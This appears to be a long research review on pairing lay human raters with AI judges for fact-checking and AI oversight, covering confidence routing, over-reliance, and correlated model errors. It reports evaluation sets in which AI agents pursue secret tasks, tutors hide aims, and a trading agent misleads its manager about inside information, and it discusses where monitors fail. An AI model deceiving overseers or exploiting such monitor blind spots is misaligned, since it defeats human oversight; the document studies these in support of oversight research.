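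The researchers ran this process 50 times per sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and its confidence was the share of runs that produced that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 runs produce the verdict "accurate", the confidence is 0.61. Confidence can't fall below 0.5 because there are only two possible verdicts.

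The human raters were 475 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. They could search the web, but the researchers had not selected them for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the most common rating became the committee answer. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on average.

The router sent people every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The first row of the table follows from the other two.

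| | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI confidence above 0.62** | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| **AI confidence 0.62 or lower** | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| **All** | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was right on about 169 and people were right on about 200. Using the human answers for these sentences adds about 30 correct answers, or 1.6% of all 1,918 sentences, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% (p = 0.012). Using human answers for every sentence would have lowered accuracy by 7 points.

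The gain took about 1,540 human ratings. At the raters' average speed of 25 an hour, that is about 61 hours of work, or two hours for each additional right answer.

As in the chest X-ray experiment, people also supplied the reference answers, which may make the human raters look better than they are. The risk is greatest for sentences with mixed evidence, which are probably common among the 280. But the scoring slightly penalized the raters by counting "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

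### Why the confidence score worked

Jain and colleagues give two reasons for the success. The AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, and human accuracy fell less on the difficult sentences. Between the confident and the uncertain group, the AI's accuracy dropped by 32 points and the human majority's by only 11. (An appendix to the study gives the human majority's overall accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which would make the human drop about 16 points.)

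Routing needs both conditions and doesn't always work this well. On the safety questions Shi and colleagues tested later, the best confidence-based routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two judges alone.

The study doesn't explain why people did better than the AI on the difficult sentences, but the AI's search tool may be part of the reason. It usually returned only a couple of sentences from each result, while a person could open the page and read the rest. If this explains the advantage, an AI that reads whole pages would remove much of it.

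Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model. In the fact-checking experiment described with the radiology studies, far fewer statements were worth sending to people when a newer model was used. The 280 sentences are therefore good evidence that a confidence score can identify cases where people outperform an AI evaluator, but not that people still do better on these particular cases.

Jain and colleagues expect people to keep an advantage on questions about human values, because human preferences define the right answers. A commenter on an earlier post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues objected that people answer such questions differently in different contexts, and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. Whichever view is right, Jain and colleagues' argument is no reason to expect people to keep an advantage on factual sentences.

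### A threshold chosen on the same data

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the highest combined scores on these 1,918 sentences. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing it, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too large. But the combined score was also higher than the AI's alone at a range of thresholds below 0.74, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

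Later experiments in the same study partially checked this result by collecting new human ratings of the same 280 sentences. A second group of unassisted raters averaged 67.3% individually, without a majority vote, which is still better than the AI's 60.5%, so the human score was not a fluke. The new ratings can't show whether the AI was unlucky on those sentences, but that is unlikely, since 60.5% is near the top of the range its confidence scores implied (50% to 62%).

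A proper check needs sentences that weren't used to set the threshold. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, setting the threshold on 40% of their questions and testing it on the rest. Their test set included 180 factual questions that call for a web search. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 86.7% of these correctly, and the human majority 69.4%. Routing questions between the model and the humans raised the score to 88.3%, or three more correct answers than the model alone.

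All three came from the 20 questions on which the AI was least confident. People were right on nine of them and the AI on six. Only the human was right on six questions, and only the AI on three. If those nine questions had been decided by coin toss, a split at least this favourable to people would occur a quarter of the time. The result points in the same direction as DeepMind's, but the sample is much too small to confirm it. Xu and colleagues had calculated that detecting a gain of DeepMind's size would take about 1,500 questions. Across all 952 test questions, which also covered science, long texts and deception, the same method raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.2%.

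The researchers also noticed a pattern that could help identify questions where people outperform the AI, without using the AI's confidence. All 12 search questions that only people got right needed a single fact, such as the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The questions that only the AI got right needed several linked facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born. Anyone can count the facts a question needs before knowing the answer. But the researchers found this pattern in questions whose results they already knew, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

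### What to show the raters

An AI that gives worse verdicts than people can still help them if it is good at finding sources. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output:

- **Search results:** the AI's queries and the extracts they returned
- **Evidence:** the quotes the AI had selected, with links, always shown together with the search results
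- **Reasoning:** the separate claims and an explanation of how the evidence bears on each
- **Verdicts:** whether the AI considered the claims and the sentence accurate
- **Confidence:** the share of runs that agreed, as a percentage and as low, medium or high

The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% is derived from the other figures in its row and was not itself published.

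| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing from the AI** | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| **Search results and evidence** | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| **Evidence, reasoning and verdicts** | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Seeing evidence without a verdict helped raters when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but clearly made raters rely on it too much. Compared with someone working alone, a rater who saw the reasoning and verdicts would wrongly overturn about 25 fewer of the AI's 169 right answers, but would also correct about 18 fewer of its 111 errors. That loss is not visible in the overall score of 69.8%. It would probably matter even more in a majority vote, because voting tends to make a group less accurate when most of its members are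 wrong.

Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence without the reasoning. When they saw only the verdict, they did somewhat worse on the cases the AI got wrong, but the difference was not quite significant. Every assisted group was warned that the AI could be wrong, but the warnings did not prevent over-reliance.

Another group saw a simple form of debate, with one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than that of people working alone. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of assistance. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

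In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unassisted raters were 67.1% accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% without the bonus, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Every form of assistance also made raters slower.

Of the nine forms, only evidence raised average accuracy significantly (p = 0.023), and one such result in nine comparisons could easily be due to chance. The researchers therefore collected more ratings with evidence, from 264 people. The majority answer was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined score on all 1,918 to 91.3%, 3.6 points better than the AI alone and 2 points better than routing to unassisted people.

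### Practised raters

Part of that 2-point gain may have come from practice. The unassisted ratings were from the first experiment, while anyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join the one with evidence. Jain and colleagues mention this possibility, and their third wave of experiments supports it.

By then, raters in the same pool had more fact-checking experience. Without assistance, the average rater judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Practice probably explains the improvement, although weaker raters may also have stopped taking part.

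| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| **AI** | 87.7% |
| **First wave, no assistance** | 89.3% |
| **Follow-up, with evidence** | 91.3% |
| **Third wave, no assistance** | 90.3% |
| **Third wave, with evidence** | 90.5% |
| **Third wave, with the AI's full output** | 88.9% |

Evidence made almost no difference to the third-wave raters. The full output, including verdicts and confidence, lowered an average rater's accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Good raters can probably find the evidence themselves, but a wrong verdict can still mislead them. Raters' experience therefore matters when choosing what to show them. Assistance that helps beginners in a test may do nothing for the same people a few months later.

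The third wave's results support routing uncertain sentences to human raters. On those sentences, all the human ratings, assisted or not, were significantly more accurate than the AI's. The best thresholds for the different kinds of assistance were also similar, and none was above 0.75. But the practised raters' majority was right on only 85.8% of all sentences, so even these raters could not have replaced the AI entirely.

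### When people know the AI's answer first

*Confirmation bias* shows that research can do little to help people who start from an AI's verdict. In its main experiment, 106 British freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew was usually right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without using other AI tools.

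Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, people in both groups did no better than if they had copied its answers.

Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those were wrong. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer," wrote one whose confidence in a wrong answer had grown. Still, participants moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right. GPT-4's poor guidance probably contributed to their mistakes. On the questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards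 the right answer.

An earlier experiment with 192 people from Prolific had similar results. Participants who chatted freely with an AI before answering were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the AI alone (75%). Those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, these arguments improved accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, so they may be worth testing on cases where an AI is known to be unreliable.

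The researchers also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants were right most often when they asked the model nothing, and conversations that ended in a wrong answer were longer on average. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the same pattern would also appear if participants answered when they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and it requires no skill at spotting the model's mistakes.

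These results don't contradict DeepMind's, because the tasks differed in two ways. First, DeepMind's raters could judge many of the sentences themselves, and were right on 61.5% of the uncertain ones that the AI got wrong, while the freelancers faced specialist questions that most had little hope of answering alone. Second, the DeepMind raters who benefited from evidence never saw the AI's verdict, but every freelancer saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research.

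The second difference is a good reason to hide the verdict, but the freelancer experiment can't show how much harm the verdict did. No group researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, and such a group might also have become more confident in wrong answers if it found misleading or overly technical websites.

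## Lay raters and AI judges on safety questions

People who oversee AI systems have to check facts, which they can usually look up, and also judge behaviour, such as whether an assistant is manipulating its user or whether a household robot should refuse an order. Two studies from 2026 compared people and AI on a wide range of these judgements. Rishub Jain, the first author of DeepMind's fact-checking study, directed both. The human judges were lay raters, people without special training in the subject. Working separately from the AI, they were less accurate than it overall, but on 9% to 13% of the questions only the people were right.

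### GPT-5-mini and 420 raters

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu and colleagues took 1,886 questions from nine sources. Three of the sources contain records of AI assistants that may be behaving deceptively, and the rest test factual knowledge, reading, science and reasoning. They recruited 420 people through Prolific and used the majority of three answers as the committee answer. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and they used its most common answer. The model was right on 98% of one set of simple factual questions, which left people almost no room to improve on it, so they set those questions aside. The results below cover their 952 test questions.

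The published accuracies imply the counts for each source in the last two columns.

| | Questions | People | GPT-5-mini | Only people right | Only AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts that need a web search** | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 11 | 42 |
| **Reading long stories** | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 16 | 51 |
| **Reasoning puzzles** | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 16 | 90 |
| **Graduate-level science** | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 9 | 30 |
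| **Very hard exam questions** | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 5 | 11 |
| **Tutors with a hidden aim** | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 7 | 6 |
| **Agents with a secret task** | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 14 | 24 |
| **Assistants that defend false answers** | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 7 | 12 |
| **All** | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 85 | 266 |

The opportunity was therefore 8.9%, and an oracle router would have scored 77.8%. The three deception sources in the last rows made up less than a fifth of the test but supplied 28 of the 85 questions that only people got right.

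Xu and colleagues read the questions on which people and the AI disagreed and found several patterns, including the contrast between single and linked facts described earlier. With the tutors, people noticed social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards personal information, while the AI detected technical threats, such as suspicious links. With the agents, people recognised misconduct that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI detected wrong actions hidden in routine work, which a judge can find only by checking each step against the instructions.

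These patterns are plausible, but some rest on very few cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* shows that GPT-5-mini misjudged only 15 of the 100 tutoring conversations in the full collection, so people could have corrected at most 15 errors. When Shi and colleagues later wrote the patterns into a router's instructions and tested the router on new questions, it did no better on average than the AI alone.

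Luck could explain many of the deception questions that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong. GPT-5-mini missed 49 of the 184 yes-or-no questions. People answered 28 of those 49 correctly, and coin tosses would get 24 or 25 right on average.

The labels for the agents raise a further doubt, because an agent counted as deceptive only if it completed its secret task. One that tried and failed counted as innocent, so a judge who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found what looked like such a case when they read records from the same source. Some of the 14 apparent human corrections may therefore be cases where the AI noticed an attempt that people missed. About two-thirds of the full set of agent records were labelled deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would probably have beaten both people and GPT-5-mini.

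The study may also understate what people can add. Its instructions allowed participants to search for information with AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Participants who used these tools would probably have repeated some of the AI's mistakes.

### Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and 416 raters

Shi and colleagues used more questions and chose tasks closer to the work of overseeing AI. In July and August 2026 they collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions in eight datasets. Three people answered each question without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each answered every question five times.

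People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7%, or about 500 questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, or about 610. An oracle router, which picks the correct judge whenever only one is right, would have scored 78.0%. The results for Gemini were similar: only the people were right on 13.2% of the questions, and only Gemini on 14.2%.

The next table covers the 3,163 questions that the researchers kept for testing. The published accuracies again imply the counts.

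| | Questions | People | Sonnet 4.6 | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cultural knowledge** | 1,227 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 134 | 156 |
| **Should a household robot refuse?** | 511 | 84.7% | 78.3% | 51 | 18 |
| **Which reply did the user prefer?** | 412 | 46.1% | 53.4% | 70 | 100 |
| **Is this AI message deceptive?** | 371 | 46.9% | 46.6% | 55 | 54 |
| **Facts that need a web search** | 240 | 80.4% | 81.2% | 24 | 26 |
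| **Reasoning puzzles** | 238 | 39.9% | 49.2% | 27 | 49 |
| **Is this AI agent suspicious?** | 106 | 61% | 68.9% | 17 | 25 |
| **When to treat groups differently** | 58 | 37.9% | 84.5% | 4 | 31 |
| **All** | 3,163 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 382 | 459 |

People clearly outperformed Sonnet only on the household tasks. In the preferred-reply and deceptive-message datasets, judges chose between two answers, and neither people nor Sonnet did measurably better than chance. Those two datasets supplied 125 of the 382 questions that only people got right, about a third, and people probably got many of those 125 right by luck.

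### Why people complement a model better than a second model does

A company could try to correct Sonnet's mistakes with another AI instead of people. Gemini is a fair comparison because its accuracy on the test questions (64.9%) was almost the same as the human committees' (64.6%). Sonnet was wrong on 33 of every 100 questions. Gemini was right on about 8 of those 33, and people were right on about 12.

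The difference comes from how often two judges fail on the same questions. The usual measure is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. It was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini but 0.41 between people and the models. A simple formula connects this to the opportunity:

opportunity = second judge's accuracy × first judge's error rate − covariance of their errors

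The covariance is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two judges' errors, whose product is about 0.225 here. With Sonnet as the first judge, the results are:

- **People:** 0.646 × 0.330 − 0.092 = 0.121
- **Gemini:** 0.649 × 0.330 − 0.135 = 0.079

Other researchers have found that models from different companies share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. Shared training data and methods may explain these correlations, but the experiment did not identify the cause.

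Adding more models to a panel of AI judges brings little new information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got about the same number from 32 models. Those models reproduced the spread of human opinion on each question about as well as two to four randomly chosen people, though people have a natural advantage when human opinion is the target.

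*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that more capable models have more strongly correlated errors. As models improve, human judges could therefore become more valuable relative to a second model, even while the total number of errors left for them to correct falls.

However, a low correlation between someone's errors and Sonnet's is not enough to make that person a useful second judge, since the errors from flipping a coin would also be uncorrelated with Sonnet's. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of strong models and those of much weaker ones, but a vote that included the weaker models was right on 91.5% of pairs, while a vote of the three strongest alone was right on 93.3%. People's errors may also be less correlated with Sonnet's partly because people make random slips.

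Faulty labels can also exaggerate the difference, because two models that both give the right answer seem to share an error when the label is wrong. If the label repeated a human mistake on five such questions in every 100, that would account for 5 of the 12 corrections that people seemed to make.

### Where people and the models disagreed

Shi and colleagues also looked for patterns in the questions that only one side got right. Each cell below gives the number of questions that only people got right, followed by the number that only the model got right.

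| | People v. Sonnet 4.6 | People v. Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Household tasks that are unsafe** | 48–2 | 20–8 |
| **Household tasks that are safe** | 1–15 | 13–14 |
| **Trading reports labelled honest** | 31–2 | 21–3 |
| **Trading reports labelled deceptive** | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| **Pairs of near-identical replies** | 42–25 | 38–25 |
| **Cultural questions, model marks several answers true** | 96–23 | 187–37 |
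| **Cultural questions, model marks one answer true** | 20–133 | 12–117 |

The first four rows depend on the right answer, so they are not niches in themselves, but a router can use the model's verdict instead.

#### Unsafe household tasks

Judges read an instruction to a household robot and decided whether the robot should carry it out or refuse. The counts here cover tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, and exclude long sequences of steps. People wanted to refuse 63 tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, and they were right about 48 of them. Tasks that Sonnet accepts are therefore a good candidate for a niche where human judges still do better, since using people's answers on all of them would correct 48 errors and introduce 15.

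People's advantage over Sonnet may reflect caution more than insight. They refused 63 tasks that Sonnet accepted, but accepted only three that Sonnet refused. Telling Sonnet to refuse when in doubt might correct many of the same errors without human review, but nobody has compared people with a more cautious Sonnet. Of the 34 tasks that people would have refused and Gemini would have carried out, people were right about 20, a split that could easily be due to chance. Since people's advantage depends on which of these two models a company uses, it may disappear when the next model is released.

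Only 11 people gave all the unassisted answers in this dataset, about 175 each. Another 11 people might draw the line between safe and unsafe differently. The labels are not always obvious either. According to one, a robot should refuse to slice a potato without guidance, which the researchers themselves call debatable.

#### Honest messages flagged as deceptive

The trading reports all come from one kind of scenario, in which an AI agent that trades shares receives inside information and later reports to its manager. The judge decides whether the report is deceptive. Sonnet flagged 35 reports that people considered honest, and the people were right about 31 of them. Gemini flagged 25 such reports, and the people were right about 21. As in breast screening, people helped by correcting false alarms, and here the advantage held for both models.

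But it doesn't extend to deception in general. In the rest of the same dataset, the published figures imply that Sonnet was right and people were wrong on about 48 messages, while the reverse was true on about 24. A company could send flagged reports of this kind to people, but would have no reason to send them every message Sonnet labels deceptive.

The definition of deception also matters. In one report labelled honest, the agent mentioned the inside tip but denied having acted on it directly. The label counts mentioning the tip as disclosure. Both models called the report deceptive, and a careful reader could agree, because the denial is misleading if the tip prompted the trade. If many of the 31 reports are like this, people and models differ mainly over what "deceptive" means. A blind panel with a precise written definition could settle whether they do.

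#### Near-identical replies

The replies come from *AttuneBench* (2026), in which people talked with an AI and gave their judgements during the conversation. The right answer is the reply the original user preferred. When the two replies were nearly identical, human raters agreed with that user more often than Sonnet did, by 42 to 25. On the other pairs, Sonnet was ahead by 75 to 28. Software can measure how similar two replies are, so the nearly identical pairs are easy to identify in advance.

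The evidence for a human advantage is weak. If people and Sonnet were equally good, a split as uneven as 42 to 25 would occur about 5% of the time, and the researchers found this one while looking through many possible patterns. The split against Gemini is even less convincing.

Missing context could explain some of the human advantage. The original user knew the whole conversation, but Shi and colleagues left out the earlier turns. In one pair, both replies made the same four points, and one ended with a question about a film that the user had watched. The user and all three raters preferred that reply, but both models chose the other. Sonnet's written explanation included the objection that the question seemed out of place without prior context. With the earlier turns, a model might well have counted the question as a sign of attention. Repeating the comparison with full conversations would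 show whether people still have an advantage.

#### Cultural questions

Each cultural question comes with four proposed answers, and the judge marks each one true or false. More than one can be true, but exactly one is true in 1,141 of the 1,227 questions (93%), so a judge who marks two or more answers true has nearly always made a mistake.

Sonnet often marked more than one answer. In those cases, only people were right on 96 questions, and only Sonnet was right on 23. Those 96 are a quarter of all the test questions that only people got right. They don't show that people know more about other cultures, because someone who expects one right answer, as in an ordinary quiz, avoids the mistake. When Sonnet also marked only one answer, it was ahead by 133 to 20.

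On this test, a company could recognise these cases from the model's answer and send them to people, but asking the model again for its single best answer would be cheaper. Until researchers try that, nobody can tell how many of the 96 corrections need a person. A fairer test of cultural knowledge would vary the number of true answers per question and use raters who know the culture.

### Lay raters and experts

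Both studies measured what lay people add, and experts might add more or less. On questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups differently, lay raters were right 38% of the time and Sonnet 85%. Lawyers and doctors would probably do much better than the lay raters, and might correct more than four of Sonnet's errors. On the hard radiology cases described earlier, fully qualified radiologists did far better than trainees. But experts might also share more of the models' errors if both rely on the same textbooks.

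The lay raters' results on the graduate-level science questions probably overstate their ability. The right answer was always the first option, and people chose the first option 38% of the time there, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues discovered this afterwards, and they say that experts could produce very different results on such questions.

Lay accuracy also varies between studies. Both studies recruited from Prolific's pool of people experienced in AI tasks and took test questions from two of the same sources. Human committees scored 69% on web-search questions in the first study and 80% in the second. On the AI agents with secret tasks, they scored 42% and 61%. The test questions were not identical, but differences this large suggest that the choice of raters, the instructions or the interface can matter as much as the choice of model. A company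 should therefore measure the accuracy of the raters it will use.

Expertise may matter less for the household tasks, where most adults can recognise a danger. A useful follow-up would give the same tasks to more lay people and to safety engineers, and check whether the engineers correct different errors.

### Hard datasets and newer models

The two studies chose their questions in nearly opposite ways. Xu and colleagues looked for datasets on which AI substantially outperformed lay people, so the 19-point gap between GPT-5-mini and people partly reflects that choice. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks that left room for improvement, so they required a model to score below 70% in a trial on 100 to 200 questions. The larger opportunity in the second study therefore doesn't show that people became more useful between the two studies.

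The second rule excluded several tasks that matter for safety. Models scored 96% at finding hidden backdoors in one set of programs, 96% on a dataset about AI systems that cheat to earn rewards, and 82% to 98% at spotting harmful computer use. People could add at most 4 points on the first two. The 12.7% opportunity thus describes tasks that models found hard, and it would be a mistake to expect the same figure across all AI oversight.

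Choosing datasets on which models score badly can also favour datasets with bad labels, because a wrong label lowers the score of a model that gives the right answer. The minimum label accuracy that Shi and colleagues set guards against this, but the doubtful cases among the agents, the trading reports and the household tasks suggest some problems remained.

Neither study tested a leading model of late 2026. GPT-5-mini dates from 2025, and models stronger than Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are now available, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were tested on code. The stronger models would probably avoid some of the errors that people corrected, particularly on factual questions and puzzles.

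Progress may be slower on judgements of safety. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the three strong models averaged 92% on general pairs of replies, and five small models that anyone can download averaged 66%. On the safety pairs, the averages were 71% and 65%. No people judged those pairs, so it is unclear whether people could correct many of the remaining errors or whether the labels are unreliable.

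The most direct way to find out is to run new models on the questions people have already answered, since the human answers remain usable when older models are replaced. That would cost little compared with recruiting another 416 people. For now, only Shi and colleagues can do this with their data, because they have not released the human ratings.

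## Why routing and AI assistance missed most human corrections

Lay raters were right and AI judges were wrong on 9% to 13% of the questions both answered. An oracle router, which always picks the correct answer when either side has it, would have gained all of those questions over the AI alone. The routers that researchers built gained at most about one percentage point across a whole study. In the larger study, people who received AI-written help before answering also corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who worked alone.

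### Routing by confidence

One of the two best routers that Xu and colleagues tried in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used the people's answer only when GPT-5-mini's confidence was low and the people's own confidence was high. On the 952 test questions, it was right 69.3% of the time, against 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone, a difference of four questions. If the true gain is 0.4 points, a study of this size has only a 5.4% chance of detecting it, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gain.

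The router sent people only nine of the 85 questions that they alone got right. GPT-5-mini's average confidence on different kinds of questions explains why.

| Who was right | Questions | GPT-5-mini's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 390 | 0.81 |
| **Only GPT-5-mini** | 266 | 0.77 |
| **Only people** | 85 | 0.65 |
| **Neither** | 211 | 0.52 |

The model was least confident on questions that people also got wrong, and sending those to people gains nothing. It was more confident on the errors people could have corrected, and its confidence on those errors overlapped heavily with its confidence on right answers. Xu and colleagues also picked the confidence threshold that worked best on the test questions themselves, and even that gained only 0.6 points.

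The router gained nothing on the three deception datasets. GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.81 on 191 questions from all eight datasets, but about 0.50, no better than chance, on the deception questions. The researchers tried 39 versions of the confidence score on the deception questions, 20 of them recalibrated, and none had an AUROC above 0.53. Recalibration can't help because it doesn't improve how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

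Some of the failure may come from the doubtful labels on agents that tried and failed, since a model that confidently detected such an attempt would be marked wrong.

The 0.81 may also overstate how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within a single task. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, each with a confidence of 0.9, and gets 90 right. It then answers 100 hard questions, each with a confidence of 0.4, and gets 30 right. Within each set, the AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence. Over all 200 questions, it is 0.81 because confidence is higher on the easy questions, where the model is right more often. Shi and colleagues warn about this effect, so they calculate some of their AUROC values within each dataset.

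### How one router can both gain and lose

Shi and colleagues tested confidence routing much more widely, in 260 configurations. These combined four confidence scores, several recalibration methods and eight datasets, and paired Sonnet and Gemini with people who had worked alone or with AI help. For each configuration, they counted whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, which favors routing, but the average result was still 0.3 points below the better of the two judges alone. When they pooled all the test questions, however, some pairings beat their AI by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

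Both results can be true because they use different comparisons and weights. The next table covers one router, which chooses between Sonnet and unassisted people based on which side's answers agree more with one another. It shows two differences in percentage points: the router's accuracy minus Sonnet's, and the router's accuracy minus that of the better judge on each dataset.

| | Questions | Compared with Sonnet | Compared with the better judge |
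|---|---|---|---|
| **Cultural knowledge** | 1,227 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| **Household robot tasks** | 511 | +1.0 | −5.4 |
| **Preferred replies** | 412 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Deceptive messages** | 371 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| **Facts that need a web search** | 240 | +4.6 | +4.6 |
| **Reasoning puzzles** | 238 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| **Suspicious agents** | 106 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| **When to treat groups differently** | 58 | −5.2 | −5.2 |
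| **Average of the eight datasets** | | +0.2 | −0.65 |
| **All questions pooled** | 3,163 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

Pooling the questions gives the cultural ones more than a third of the weight, while averaging over datasets gives them the same weight as the 58 questions about treating groups differently. The household tasks account for most of the remaining difference. On those tasks, the router did slightly better than Sonnet, but people alone would have done much better than the router.

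The pooled gain is real but unimpressive, at 29 more right answers than Sonnet alone. Simply giving people every household task and Sonnet everything else would have added 33. That rule benefits from hindsight, but anyone can recognise a household task before knowing the answer.

A confidence score also describes only the AI, not the person, and in Shi and colleagues' data low AI confidence did not always mean that people did better. When at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed and only one judge was right, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times on cultural questions, but on puzzles people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times. The researchers also trained an estimator to predict whether a person would be right, but its AUROC was only 0.61.

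### Mistakes that a model repeats

Self-consistency measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times, so it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 questions that people would have corrected, and Gemini did so on 18. People were also unanimous on these questions, but the router chose the AI's answer when both sides were unanimous.

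Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated errors in Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. They counted an error as repeated if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. For one Llama model answering science questions, a self-consistency score had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied and 0.46 when they were repeated.

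Reasoning before answering seems to make models repeat the same wrong answer more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, leaving the models otherwise unchanged. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% in the smaller model. It rose in all ten comparisons across five datasets. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so a router would have fewer errors to find, but each would be harder to detect from disagreement between answers. These were small models answering mathematics and exam questions, so the size of the effect may differ for safety judgements by current models.

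### Written rules about where people do better

Confidence scores ignore what a question is about. Shi and colleagues therefore gave a language model written rules, based on the patterns in the earlier study, and had it choose a judge after reading only the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was both the router and the AI judge. Its instructions were to choose the AI unless a question clearly belonged to one of these classes:

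- **Searchable facts** about named people, places, films and so on
- **Social manipulation**, such as pressing a user for personal information
- **Everyday fraud**, such as impersonation and familiar scams
- **Mechanical work**, such as counting the characters in a text
- **Cultural intuition**, such as what people find funny or appropriate

Technical reasoning, details in long documents, obscure facts and step-by-step checks of an agent's work stayed with the AI.

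On average over the eight datasets, the router was 1.1 points less accurate than GPT-5.4-mini alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 15 points less accurate than an oracle router. Adding eight worked examples to the instructions made almost no difference.

The router did beat the AI, GPT-5.4-mini, by 4.6 points on the deceptive messages, which come from the Liar's Bench dataset. But people alone beat the AI by 11.6 points, so sending people a random 40% of the messages would have gained as much. On the cultural questions, from CulturalBench, the router was 6.9 points worse than the AI and about as accurate as people alone, presumably because it sent people nearly every question. In both cases the result depended mainly on which judge was better on the whole dataset.

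Shi and colleagues conclude that human advantages may be highly specific to a domain. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't cleanly test whether the earlier patterns carry over, because the AI judge and the raters changed along with the tasks, and some of the patterns came from only a few cases. Xu and colleagues had also found that people did better on single facts and GPT-5-mini did better on linked ones, but the routing rule based on this finding sent chains of searchable facts to people as well. The router gave people 98% of the web-search questions and did 4.2 points worse than the AI on them, though this difference could be due to chance.

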